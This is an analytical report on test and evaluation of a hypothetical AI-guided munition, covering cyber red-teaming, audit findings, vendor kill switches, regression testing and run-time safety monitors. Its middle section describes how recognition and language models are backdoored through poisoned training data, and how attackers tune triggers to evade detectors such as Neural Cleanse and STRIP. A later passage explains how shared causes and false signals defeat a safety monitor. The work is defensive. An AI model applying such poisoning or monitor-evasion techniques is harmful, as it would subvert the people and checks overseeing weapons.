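In cooperative tests, engineers help the testers look for weaknesses. They may hand over design documents, passwords and source code so that testers can spend less time learning how the munition works and more time finding its flaws. A software tool compares the munition's programs with the National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known flaws. This scan is quick but reveals little about code that the contractor wrote specially for the munition.

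Testers therefore also try to break in. They may send malformed messages between the camera and the flight computer to see whether either accepts data from an unauthorised source. The Department of War lists soldering equipment and logic analysers among the common tools for examining electronics that do not use internet protocols, including many of those inside a munition.

Testers can also reverse-engineer the finished software to see what it does, but the contractor's intellectual property rights may prevent this. The department therefore wants contracts to provide, where applicable, for source code or the right to reverse-engineer. If a contract omits this clause, the programme may later have to buy the right from a company with no competitors.

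Before any attack, testers may search the system for existing malicious code. Otherwise they could mistake an old intrusion for normal behaviour and use it as the baseline. They must run every planned test, even if they know a component will fail. Without this rule, a programme could get a better report by leaving its weakest component out of the trial.

#### Adversarial tests

In an adversarial test, a red team attacks while a military unit uses the system on a mission. The unit has its ordinary operators and cyber defenders, and engineers no longer help the attackers. The US Department of Defense requires testers to consider three starting positions for the red team:

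- It has no access to the equipment or the software.
- It can reach the software but not the equipment.
- It has access to both.

Testers must try all three unless one does not apply. The list omits physical access without access to the software, which an enemy soldier who finds an unexploded munition would have. A test plan for the munition should include this case.

Red teams seldom have as much time as a real enemy. An official may therefore give them a "white card", which means that everyone assumes a step, such as stealing a password, has succeeded so that the rest of the attack can go ahead. The result doesn't show how hard the password would be to steal, so the report has to record which steps the team actually carried out. The Department of War requires developmental test reports to describe any use of white cards.

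Some attacks could destroy equipment or spread to other networks. Testers run these on a cyber range, a closed copy of the system and its network, or on expendable munitions.

### Detection, recovery and the mission

Testers assess whether the system and its defenders can prevent, notice and contain an attack, and recover from it. Suppose the red team enters a munition's planning computer at 08:00 with a stolen password. At 08:40 it starts moving the corners of every search box by 3 km. The defenders notice at 11:10, disconnect the computer at 11:30 and have a clean one working by 15:00.

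The defenders took 3 hours and 10 minutes to detect the intruder and 2 hours and 30 minutes to detect the harmful change. They took another 3 hours and 50 minutes to recover. If the crew launched six munitions between 08:40 and 11:10, all six searched the wrong area. The unit could not launch any munitions from 11:30 to 15:00. If the helicopters had been due to cross at 10:00, detection within two hours would still have been too late. The Department of War therefore bases its recovery standard on the time the mission allows.

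Throughout this attack, the munition would also have met requirement 5, which lets it load only mission files with a valid digital signature from an authorised unit. The planning computer belonged to an authorised unit and signed the false files as usual.

An average detection time can mislead because it covers only the attacks that defenders notice. Suppose the red team makes ten attacks in five days, and the defenders notice six of them after an average of 40 minutes but never notice the other four. A report that gave only the average would leave out the four most successful attacks. Testers should also find out what the defenders knew in advance, as the US Department of Defense requires, because people who expect an attack that week will watch their screens more closely.

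Operators have missed even obvious attacks during tests. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed test reports in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). In one test, the attackers rebooted a weapon system, and its operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. In another, the intrusion alarm detected the attackers, but users ignored it because it was always red. These are single cases, but they show why tests should count false alarms and ordinary crashes as well as attacks.

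### Hidden triggers in a trained model

People can read the instructions in a conventional program, but nobody can tell what a recognition model will do by reading the millions of numbers produced by its training. Someone who tampers with the training can exploit this to plant a hidden trigger, often called a backdoor. The model behaves normally until its input contains a particular pattern, and then gives the answer the attacker wants.

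Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated this with road signs in *BadNets* (2017). They added pictures of stop signs with small stickers on them to the training data and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The trained model classified more than 90 per cent of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs, but it recognised ordinary signs about as well as a model trained without these pictures.

The adversarial patterns described earlier exploit weaknesses that the model already has, whereas an attacker who plants a trigger creates the weakness and can choose a convenient pattern, such as three strips of tape on a roof. The trigger could make the invented munition ignore real targets or attack buses.

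The poisoned model can score exactly as well as a clean one if none of the 100,000 pictures in the independent test set shows the three strips. More flights over ordinary traffic won't reveal the poisoning either. Testers also can't try every pattern. There are about 69 billion ways to fill a grid of 6 by 6 squares with black and white, and at 1,000 pictures a second, testing one picture of each would take more than two years. Varying the colour, size and position would multiply the number of pictures.

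#### How little poison is enough

A very large set of training data may not protect a model from a few bad items. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. In each case, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a chosen phrase. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up only about 0.00016 per cent of its training text.

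The figure of 250 does not apply directly to the munition, because its model processes pictures and because making a language model produce gibberish is simpler than making a weapon attack a bus. But the result is a good reason to distrust percentage limits. If a programme lets 0.1 per cent of 2 million pictures come from unchecked sources, that is 2,000 pictures, which may be far more than an attacker needs.

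#### Searching for triggers

Engineers can check the training pictures for poisoning. Wrong labels are the obvious sign, and a second person can relabel a sample to find them. But some attackers alter only the pictures and leave the labels correct, so this check would miss the altered pictures.

Testers can also examine the finished model for hidden triggers. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang et al., 2019) calculates, for each possible label, the smallest patch that would make the model give that label to almost any picture. A hidden trigger is a shortcut, so the label it leads to should need an unusually small patch. This works best for a model with many labels. If the munition's model has only two, "target" and "not target", testers have almost nothing to compare the suspicious patch with.

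*STRIP* (Gao and colleagues, 2019) checks each picture while the model is in use by blending it with several others. The label of an ordinary picture usually changes from blend to blend, while a strong trigger keeps the label the same. In the paper's tests, the method missed fewer than 1 per cent of pictures with a trigger when set to reject 1 per cent of clean ones. At that setting, a camera that takes 30 pictures a second would still produce about 18 false alarms a minute. The method also relies on the trigger working in nearly any picture, including a blended one, so it might miss a trigger that works only on buses.

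Researchers measure such failure rates on triggers that they or their colleagues planted. A real attacker can download the same detection tools and adjust a trigger until the tools no longer detect it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who controls the training can plant a trigger that no feasible amount of ordinary testing will expose. Even with the clean model for comparison, testers who could only feed inputs to the two models would be unable to find an input on which their outputs differ.

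That proof concerns an attacker who builds the model. Someone who can only slip pictures into the training data has less control and may leave more traces, so searching is still worthwhile. But a clean search result is weak evidence on its own, so the defence has to begin earlier, by controlling who can access the data and the model.

The Department of War deals briefly with unauthorised access and control. It tells testers to consider poisoned data, altered model parameters and model theft. Under "threat hunting", it also suggests automated fuzzing (feeding a system large numbers of varied inputs) to set off hidden triggers while instruments record the effects. It gives no measure of how much fuzzing is enough.

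### Signatures and records of origin

A digital signature lets the munition check that a file came from an approved source and has not changed since it was signed. The builder calculates a short fingerprint from the file, then signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The munition recalculates the fingerprint and uses the matching public key to check the signature. Changing a single number in the recognition model changes the fingerprint, so the check fails.

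Testers can directly check many of a munition's protections against unauthorised software. They change one bit of a signed file and confirm that the munition rejects it. They cut the power halfway through an update. They try to install an old version with a genuine signature, because an enemy who knows of a flaw in that version may try to reinstall it. They also withdraw a signing key, as the builder would after a theft, and measure how long munitions in distant depots continue to accept it.

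A digital signature shows who approved a file but not whether it had already been tampered with. If someone poisoned the model during training, the builder will sign the poisoned model. Engineers therefore also need records of the training data that show who took, labelled and changed each picture, with a digital fingerprint to reveal later alterations.

If investigators learn that an enemy had a spy at one of six companies that labelled pictures for the munition, engineers with good records of who handled each picture can remove that company's pictures and retrain the model from the start. Otherwise, they may have to discard the whole set. The records also let testers look hardest for tampering where one person handled many pictures alone.

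An enemy may also tamper with a weapon's components. The Department of War requires efforts to establish where software, firmware and hardware came from, and a check for suppliers that the government has excluded. It advises concentrating supply-chain tests on parts that matter most to the mission and are easy for an enemy to reach. Taking samples apart catches widespread tampering but may miss a few altered parts. If an enemy has altered the circuit boards in 10 of 1,000 munitions, a random sample of 20 has only about an 18 per cent chance of including one. Testers would do better to spend much of their effort on the processor and the arming circuit, and on how those parts reached the factory.

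### When the enemy has the munition

An enemy that captures a munition can study the hardware for as long as it likes. Its engineers may try to extract the recognition model, so that they can design patterns against it, or the keys that protect the command link. Anti-tamper measures make this slower and more expensive. Designers can encrypt the stored model, remove the connectors used during development and add a circuit that erases the keys when someone opens the case.

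To test these measures, a programme can give a specialist laboratory ten munitions and record how long the laboratory takes to extract each secret. If the laboratory needs five days to extract the keys and the army can replace them within two, the keys are protected well enough against that laboratory. The model must be protected for much longer because a replacement may take months to develop.

The test should include munitions in the condition an enemy would find them in. An erasing circuit that needs power may not work once the battery is flat, and a crash may break the switch that detects an opened case. Testers also need to know whether breaking into one munition gives access to others. The laboratory has to open only one if all 1,000 munitions share a key, but has to start again for each munition if the keys are different.

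Anti-tamper measures can also disable a working weapon. A hard landing in a transport aircraft might set off the circuit that erases a munition's keys, and the crew would discover the loss only when the munition failed to arm. Testers should drop, shake, heat and freeze munitions with the circuit switched on, and count how many lose their keys. The Department of War only instructs testers to assess anti-tamper measures, so each programme has to set its own test conditions and limits.

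### What audits have found

GAO's 2018 review is still the fullest public account of how well American weapons resisted testers' attempts to break into them. Between 2012 and 2017, testers routinely found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development. In one case, two people needed an hour to get into a system and a day to take full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. According to one test report, a programme had corrected only one of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment.

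The review is old and does not name the weapons, so it doesn't show how a particular system would perform today. The uncorrected vulnerabilities are perhaps its most useful finding for a test plan, because a programme gains little from discovering flaws if nobody has the money or the duty to fix them. In 2021, GAO examined the contracts of five weapon programmes and found that three had no cybersecurity requirements when the government awarded them. In its current manual, the Department of War addresses both problems by telling programmes to put cyber tests and responsibility for repairs into contracts, track each deficiency and test the fixes.

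A more recent case is the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), software that commands weapons and is meant to connect data and communications across a force. Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and smaller companies. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for NGC2's security authorisation, signed a memo on 5 September 2025 that found "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance".

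Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) reports that Chiulli recommended treating the prototype as "very high risk". He cited the "likelihood of an adversary gaining persistent undetectable access", according to Reuters text republished by The Sunday Guardian. The Army could not control who saw which data, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, adds that several applications from other companies had severe vulnerabilities.

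Anduril disputed the memo, saying it reflected an outdated state of the programme, according to a later Reuters report by Stone. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, Particle.news reports. Leo Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said that engineers had resolved most of the problems within days or weeks, though one application still needed work.

These replies don't contradict the memo. A prototype can have serious flaws in September and have most of them fixed by October, and developmental testing is meant to find flaws early. Palantir's answer covers only its own product, while the memo also criticised missing controls in the system as a whole. But the companies and the Army all had an interest in the programme's success, and none of the replies amounts to an independent retest. Missing activity records are worse than an ordinary bug, because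 defenders need them to notice an insider and work out afterwards what that person changed.

The Army went ahead with NGC2 and in June 2026 chose Anduril, with Palantir, to provide its common data layer (Breaking Defense, 2026). Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes the security work that summer. Joe Welch, who oversees the modernisation of Army command systems, said that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the operational environment. Security teams keep scanning software in use, and Army Cyber Command has assessed the system's defences alongside its trials. Scans are good at finding known flaws in applications, but it takes a red team working against the system's real defenders to test whether an intruder could still stay hidden.

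If the invented munition received the positions of friendly units through such a network, its testers would need that answer too, because an intruder could endanger those units by changing the map without accessing the munition itself.

### Should the vendor be able to stop the system?

The presidential memorandum that ordered the update of Directive 3000.09 also restricts the companies that supply military AI. Through contracts or other means, the White House wants to ensure that no commercial entity or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule covers weapons and the software around them, and it applies to what a company is able to do, regardless of its intent.

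The sentence is ambiguous because the words about approval might apply only to modifying a system, in which case a company could never hold the power to disable one. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) supports a milder reading, that a company may disable, degrade or modify a system if it has prior approval. Its summary also omits the word "materially", so a company relying on it might seek approval for every small correction.

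The White House tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year, for instance for testing or urgent operations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reads the clause as a ban on "kill switches", with ending contracts as the last resort. Ending a contract would not remove a switch already in the software, so testers would still have to check for one.

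Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) describes the memorandum as partly a response to a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The case for the clause does not depend on who was right in that dispute. A commander who plans an operation around a system needs to know that a company can't withdraw it halfway through. SpaceX's decision to block Starlink for Russian users in Ukraine showed how much a supplier can affect a battle. A remote switch also adds a point of entry, since an enemy who broke into the vendor could use the switch against every system at once. If a vendor changes a model without telling anyone, the test results are for a version no longer in use.

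The argument against requiring government approval before a vendor acts is that vendors often learn of faults first. A company may discover a hidden trigger in a model that it sells to many customers, and its engineers know best how to repair it. If it found one in the munition's model and the government took ten days to approve any action, a force that launches 30 munitions a day would send out 300 with the fault. The White House's definition of controllability includes the ability to take corrective action, and a rule that delays correction would weaken that ability.

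The case for the clause seems stronger for a munition that carries its model on board. The vendor has no link to the munition in flight, so it could not halt an attack. It can usefully provide a fast warning and a repair, and a contract can require both without giving the vendor the power to disable the munitions. The government could then ground them itself. The argument is less clear for command software on a vendor's servers, because whoever runs a server can turn it off. To meet the clause there, the government would need its own copy of the system and people who could run and repair it without the company.

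Most of the benefit of vendor repairs would remain if the munition accepted only updates signed by both the vendor and the government, and the government alone could order a halt. Testers would try to install an update signed only by the vendor, which the munition should refuse. They would also stage an emergency in which the vendor reports a dangerous fault at two in the morning, and measure how long the last unit takes to stop launching.

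## Changes after testing and limits enforced in use

A test result applies only to the version of the weapon that was tested. Suppose the invented munition's recognition model flags too many tractors as targets, so its developers retrain it with more pictures of tractors. In the invented figures given earlier, the model wrongly flagged 21 of 700 tractors and 12 of 150 buses. The new version flags only 2 of the tractors but 27 of the buses. Total false alerts fall from 99 to 95, so the overall error rate improves slightly, but the error rate for buses rises from 8 to 18 per cent.

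Retraining can do this because it adjusts many of the model's internal values at once. Engineers can't be sure that correcting how the model treats tractors will leave its other behaviour unchanged. Even training again on the same pictures can produce a different model. DoD's binding test manual, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), tells testers to take this into account.

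### What the rules require after a change

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate verification, validation and testing of any change made after a weapon's initial operational tests, to make sure that critical safety features have not become worse. Testers should use automated tools, including simulation, whenever feasible, and must identify any new operating states.

An operating state is what the weapon is doing at a given moment, such as searching, diving or waiting for a lost link to return. The state transition matrix lists which states can follow which. DOT&E can order extra tests for each new or revised state. A change to the matrix may require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

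Suppose the munition originally ended its search when it lost its link, and an update lets it attack for five minutes after its last contact. The update may take only a few lines of code, but it lets the munition go from "link lost" to "diving", which it could not do before. Under the directive, that could justify more testing than a much longer update to the crew's map display. If an update changes the algorithms, targets, mission, surroundings or expected countermeasures enough, the weapon also needs new approval from senior officials.

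The directive has no separate clause on weapons that learn in use. The rule on "any further changes" would seem to cover them, but it is framed around changes that people make and then test. If a munition adjusted its recognition model during a search, nobody could test the new version before the munition's next decision. In its manual, DoD tells operational testers to characterise unexpected behaviour as a system learns from the data it encounters, but the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning.

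The simplest solution is to freeze the recognition model before launch. The munition records sensor data, developers retrain the model on the ground, and testers examine the new version before any unit receives it. Some adjustment in flight is still acceptable if testers can test its whole range. For example, navigation software may estimate the error in the munition's accelerometers during a flight. Testers can check the munition's behaviour with that estimate at its highest and lowest permitted values and at points in between.

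### Deciding what to repeat

Regression testing means repeating earlier tests after a change to check whether anything that worked has stopped working. For the munition, testers might keep a fixed set of 400 critical scenarios, including a bus in low sun, a friendly vehicle with a broken beacon, a power cut in minute 39 and every situation that led to a mistake in earlier trials. They run each new version through the same scenarios so that they can compare it directly with the last one.

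One run of each scenario is too few. If a new version fails a scenario one time in ten, a single run has a 10 per cent chance of revealing the failure, while 30 runs have a 96 per cent chance. Running 400 scenarios 30 times each makes 12,000 runs, which ten simulators can finish in 40 hours if each run covers only the two minutes around the critical decision.

If the comparison for each of the 400 scenarios has a 5 per cent chance of showing a decline that isn't real, about 20 will give false alarms. Testers should rerun every scenario that shows a decline and judge it on the new runs alone. They should keep some scenarios secret from the developers, as with the independent image set. They should also add scenarios as the war changes without removing old ones, because an old fault can return.

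A fixed test set covers only known dangers, so testers also need to compare the old and new versions on fresh material. One method DoD lists is differential testing, which gives the same inputs to similar programs and treats any disagreement as a sign of a fault. Testers can run thousands of recorded searches through both versions without first labelling every vehicle, then examine only the cases where the versions disagree. However, each recording follows the path the old version flew, so it no longer applies to the new version after the point where the new version would have turned differently.

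This comparison also helps to show how much the earlier trials still count. The new version's rate of wrong attacks can't exceed the old version's rate plus the share of searches in which the two decide differently. Suppose the old version made no wrong attacks in 2,995 searches, which puts its rate below 1 in 1,000, and the two versions made the same decisions in about 30,000 simulated searches, which puts the share that differ below 1 in 10,000. Each of these limits has 95 per cent confidence, so the new version's rate is below 1.1 in 1,000 with at least 90 per cent confidence. This result narrowly misses requirement 2, which allows 1 wrong attack in 1,000 searches, so some new trials would still be necessary. A retrained model's decisions will probably differ from the old one's more often, and the earlier trials will then count for less.

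To decide how much to repeat, engineers trace which functions depend on the part they changed. A plan for the munition might set these minimums:

| Change | What testers repeat |
|---|---|
| New map colours on the crew's screen | Display checks and a short trial with crews |
| Correction to the 40-minute clock | Proofs of the clock's logic, power cuts on the bench, the fixed scenarios |
| Retrained recognition model | Independent image set, the fixed scenarios, comparison with the old version, flights over mixed traffic |
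| New camera or processor | All the tests for a retrained model, plus bench tests with the real hardware and flights that include the dive |
| New lost-link action | Tests of every path into and out of the new state, then operational trials |
| New type of target | Almost everything, after a revision of the operating envelope |

Tracing what a change affects can go wrong. A new camera driver might look harmless but deliver each picture a tenth of a second late, so that the munition misjudges a moving vehicle's position. Testers should therefore run the fixed scenarios on the complete munition software after every change, including those that seem unrelated to safety.

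### Updates every few days or weeks

A programme that updates its software every two weeks produces 26 versions a year, too many to put each through full flight trials. Repeating 3,000 full searches for a single version would take 83 days on one simulator. Finishing before the next update would require six simulators running day and night, and a failure on the last day would leave no time for repairs.

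The Pentagon's latest software rules favour fast updates. Kirsten Davies, chief information officer of the Department of War (DoW), signed DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) on 31 August, and it took effect on 8 September. It describes software as an evolving system that is "never done". It covers all the department's software, not only weapons, except research and prototype software that has not yet moved into acquisition or operational use.

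Development teams are to test and run security scans continuously rather than as "final gates", and to automate this work as far as practical so that developers, users and testers get results with every code change. Developmental and operational testing become one continuous series, although testers still evaluate the data separately for each purpose. Operational testers must accept automated test results and data from systems in use as evidence if these are validated and realistic enough. DoW also requires periodic cyber tests by independent government teams, because automated checks supply only part of the evidence.

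Frequent updates work best for software that testers can examine fully on a computer. An automated test can confirm overnight that the munition still rejects an unsigned mission file, but it can't show how well a retrained model performs with dust on a real lens. A sensible programme would update its mission-planning software every fortnight and the munition's recognition model less often, with test flights before each release. It could also send a new version to one unit first, though that unit's munitions would still have to pass their safety tests beforehand.

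In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) ask whether existing purchasing routes can keep pace with AI, whose models and data keep changing. The software acquisition pathway, which the Pentagon now prefers for all software programmes, is built for rapid delivery in small steps. This route may speed up the paperwork, but it does not reduce the time needed for flight tests.

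#### Code written by AI

The instruction treats AI-written code as "unverified input". The code must pass the same or similar reviews and security tests as code written by people. A person must also review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. Developers remain fully accountable for the result. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) notes that this could leave personnel responsible if things go badly.

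Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. If an AI tool turns out to make a particular mistake often, engineers can use the record to find every program it helped to write. A prototype munition could be exempt from this rule during development, but when it moved into acquisition, its programme might have to reconstruct the record for code that an AI tool wrote years earlier.

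Two weaknesses remain. One is that a person can approve code without understanding it, especially in large amounts, and the instruction sets no minimum review time or maximum amount of code. If an AI tool rewrites 6,000 lines of the munition's arming software in an afternoon, a careful engineer who can review 300 lines an hour will need 20 hours to review them. The other weakness is in testing, where DoW rightly requires review of AI-written tests as well as AI-written programs. If the same tool writes both and misreads "40 minutes from launch" as "40 minutes from entering the box", the wrong program will pass the wrong test. Someone who has not seen the code should write the tests for safety functions from the requirements.

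### How a run-time limit works

Testing can't cover every situation, so designers can add a separate, simpler mechanism that stops the weapon when it is about to break a set limit. In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense calls this run-time assurance. It describes a "wrapper", or monitor, around the autonomous software that can put the system into a safe condition. The wrapper is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same response.

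In the munition, the monitor might work like this:

1. Before launch, it loads the corners of the search box, the time limit and the permitted target type from a signed mission file.
2. Several times a second, it reads the munition's position, the clock, the reported target and signals from the battery, camera and processor.
3. When the main software asks to attack, the monitor checks every limit and unlocks the arming circuit only if all of them are met.
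4. During the dive, it keeps checking. If the munition breaks a limit, the monitor locks the warhead and orders the munition to turn away.
5. It records the breach and what it did.

The response depends on the breach and on the time left:

| What the monitor watches | Example of a breach | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The estimate, with its uncertainty, reaches the edge of the box | Block the attack and turn back |
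| Time | The search reaches minute 40 | End the search and make the warhead safe |
| Target type | The object is 12 metres long, but the target vehicle is 7 | Block the attack, or ask the crew if the link works and the munition is not yet diving |
| System health | The camera repeats the same picture | Break off and move to a safe place |

The target check is the weakest, because a monitor simple enough to verify can measure an object's length and perhaps its heat, but can't recognise an air-defence vehicle the way the main model can. It would stop an attack on a 12-metre bus but allow one on a 7-metre lorry.

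A monitor can also block attacks it should allow. If the munition would hit its target in 84 per cent of searches and the monitor wrongly blocks 1 in 20 of those attacks, the success rate falls to 79.8 per cent, just below the 80 per cent in requirement 1. Testers therefore need to measure how often the monitor blocks attacks it should allow and how often it allows attacks it should block. The Department of Defense lists other drawbacks, including extra complexity, a heavier processor load and the difficulty of defining a safe boundary when many quantities vary together. The monitor also needs verification and validation.

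The guidebook describes safety benefits and faster testing but reports no trial that measured either. The best-known working example is on a crewed aircraft, the American F-16 fighter, which has carried an automatic ground-collision avoidance system since 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls it upright and pulls up. The US Air Force credits it with saving several pilots. This is encouraging evidence for limits on position and movement but little evidence for target checks, which, unlike terrain checks, must cope with deliberate disguise.

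### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove or disprove that a design meets a stated property. It aims to cover every possible state of a system, while ordinary tests only sample its behaviour. In model checking, engineers describe the system as a finite set of states, and a program searches for any that break the property. Theorem proving, in which engineers use software to help build a mathematical proof, can handle more complicated designs. Static analysis examines the code without running it and can find faults such as two processes that wait for each other forever.

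These methods suit the monitor because it is small. Suppose it has six operating states, five yes-or-no inputs, such as "inside the box", and a clock that counts from 0 to 2,400 seconds. That gives 6 × 32 × 2,401 combinations, or about 461,000, and a computer can check them all quickly. The recognition model receives pictures of many thousands of numbers each, so nobody can check every possible picture. Engineers also have no exact definition of "looks like an air-defence vehicle" to prove the model against.

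A proof could show that the monitor never unlocks the arming circuit after second 2,400, or while the "inside the box" input is "no". It could also show that no sequence of commands lets the munition resume an attack after an abort. Such a proof is much stronger evidence than 3,000 successful trials, because it covers every combination within the model.

The proof cannot show that the inputs are true, that a relay will open in the cold, or that 40 minutes was a sensible limit. If the position is wrong, the monitor will apply its rule perfectly to the wrong place. The model used in the proof may also omit something that happens in reality. If it has no power cuts, engineers can prove that the clock never passes 2,400 seconds, yet a restart in flight could reset the clock to zero and allow a second search of 40 minutes. Testers therefore still need to cut the power on a bench and see what the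 real clock does. The Department of Defense also warns that formal verification needs expensive expertise, becomes hard to compute for large systems and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world.

### When the monitor and the main system fail together

Suppose the main system makes a mistake in 1 engagement in 100, and the monitor misses 1 mistake in 100. If the two fail independently, a mistake gets past both in:

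0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 engagement in 10,000

Independence is often a poor assumption. If the main system and the monitor use the same camera, dirt on the lens may cause the mistake and also hide it from the monitor. Let *s* be the share of the main system's mistakes that come from a shared cause that always blinds the monitor. If the monitor misses 1 in 100 of the rest, the joint failure rate is:

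0.01 × (*s* + 0.01(1 − *s*))

| Share of mistakes with a shared cause | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 920 |
| 1 in 2 | about 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

A shared cause behind only one mistake in ten makes the joint failure rate 11 times higher. Improving the monitor's logic would hardly help, because the rate would still be 1 in 1,000 even if the monitor caught all the other mistakes.

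A false navigation signal is worse because an enemy can cause the failure on purpose. If the signal shifts the munition's estimated position by 3 km, and the main software chooses a vehicle outside the box, the monitor uses the same false position and registers the vehicle as inside. Both then approve the attack, and the monitor gives no protection in any engagement under that signal.

Designers can reduce the overlap by giving the monitor its own accelerometers and making it stop the munition if its position estimate and the main system's move too far apart. But the monitor's estimate will drift, so an enemy who shifts the false position slowly may escape notice. A separate processor and power supply prevent one crash from disabling both systems. If the monitor's updates also require a different signing key, an intruder who uses a stolen key to alter the recognition model can't use that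 key to remove the limits.

Testers have to measure the overlap instead of assuming that it is zero. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor misses no more than 1 mistake in 100, it must catch 299 mistakes in a row. The main system makes only one mistake in 100 engagements, so waiting for 299 would take about 30,000 engagements. Testers can insert mistakes instead, but these may be easier to catch than real ones. If they change a label from "bus" to "target", for example, the monitor still receives a clear picture of a bus. They should therefore create the cause of a mistake, such as a dirty lens or a false signal, and let it affect both systems.

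### Testing the stop function

A stop command is useful only if it takes effect before impact. For operator-supervised weapons, the Department of Defense sets the deadline at "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Testers can turn this into a time limit by adding up every delay. Suppose the munition begins its dive 400 metres from a bus and flies at 50 metres per second, so that it would hit the bus after 8 seconds. With invented delays, a crew that only just meets the 5-second limit in requirement 6 would need:

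| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| The picture reaches the crew's screen | 0.6 |
| The crew recognise the bus and press abort | 5.0 |
| The command reaches the munition | 0.4 |
| The munition checks the command and starts to turn | 0.2 |
| The munition turns far enough to miss | 2.0 |
| Total | 8.2 |

The crew would meet requirement 6, but the munition would still hit the bus. The programme should set the abort deadline by working backwards from impact. Here the crew must press abort within 4.8 seconds of the bus's first appearance. If a munition starts its dive closer in, the programme needs either a faster crew or a rule against starting that dive.

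The monitor doesn't need to wait for an image or a person's response. If it takes 0.1 seconds to detect a breach, it can turn the munition away until about 105 metres from impact. After that, it is too late to make the munition miss, but the monitor may still have time to make the warhead safe so that it hits without exploding.

On a range, testers should use inert warheads and empty target vehicles, and trigger the stop at every half-second of the dive. They should record where the munition lands as well as whether it missed, because turning away from a bus may send it into a house. Dive angle, wind and a cold battery can lengthen the turn. They should also report the share of stops that came in time, since an average link delay of 0.4 seconds could include one command in ten that takes 2 seconds.

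The stop must also work when other parts of the system have failed. Testers can freeze the main processor in mid-dive and check that the monitor still locks the warhead. They can also send an abort just as the munition changes from searching to diving, when software may lose a command. After a successful abort, they should leave the bus in view and let the search continue, to see whether the munition attacks the bus again a minute later.

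Test crews need their own way to stop a trial, and the Department of Defense recommends building emergency stop buttons and interlocks into the equipment they use to control it. If only the test equipment has such a stop, a trial counts as evidence about the munition that soldiers will receive only if testers removed the stop or did not use it.

### Monitoring weapons in service

Testing has to continue after soldiers receive the weapon, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many serious failures are very rare. The Department of Defense therefore recommends continuous monitoring, further trials in realistic scenarios and red-team attacks on systems already in service. It acknowledges that this requires money and staff and may disrupt operations. Before a weapon enters service, senior officials must also verify that someone is watching for changes in its surroundings,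 its data and the way people use it.

For each search, the munition should record:

- the versions of its software, recognition model and mission file
- its position, with the estimated uncertainty
- the pictures and scores behind each decision
- every intervention by the monitor
- the time of each command and the state of the link

Investigators need this detail to distinguish a coding error from a faulty sensor or a gap in the training data, since each requires a different repair.

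Records are harder to collect from a munition than from a car. A successful munition destroys itself and its memory, so it has to transmit its records before impact, and jamming may block them. The records that survive may come mostly from flights with a good link or from munitions that never attacked, which would make the weapon look safer than it is. Units should report how many munitions they launched and how many records arrived, so that analysts know how many are missing. Analysts also need reconnaissance to find out what each munition hit, because if the model mistook a lorry for a target, the munition's own record will contain the same error.

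#### Detecting drift

Data drift is a change in what a system encounters compared with the data used to train and test it. DoD requires testers to make it possible to detect drift promptly. Suppose 4 per cent of vehicles received doubtful scores, between 0.4 and 0.6, during the munition's trials. In its first week over a new region, the munition scores 1,000 vehicles, and 70 fall in that range. Analysts would expect 40, with a standard deviation of about 6 if the vehicles are independent. The difference is almost five standard deviations, far too large to be explained by chance.

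The alarm detects a change in the inputs, which may or may not mean that the munition makes more mistakes. It can also miss a serious failure. If the enemy repaints its vehicles and the model labels them all as lorries with high confidence, the number of doubtful scores will not rise. People therefore also have to check a random sample of the pictures, including those with high confidence scores.

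#### Withdrawal and retesting

Under the DoD manual, each programme must set its own criteria for triggering new operational tests after fielding. It should set them before the first incident, when there is less pressure to keep the weapon in use.

One wrong attack does not prove that the munition is worse than its tests indicated. If its true rate is 1 in 1,000, a force that launches 1,000 munitions has a 63 per cent chance of at least one wrong attack. Two in the first 100 launches would be much stronger evidence, because a munition that only just met requirement 2 would have less than a 0.5 per cent chance of making that many. After even a single attack on a bus, commanders may want to halt launches until someone has examined the records, since the cause may still be present.

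The programme could set milder responses for weaker signs of a problem. For example, if the monitor intervenes twice as often as in trials, commanders might restrict the munition to open country while testers investigate. After any confirmed wrong attack, testers should recreate it, add it to the fixed scenarios and use it to test both the current version and the proposed repair.

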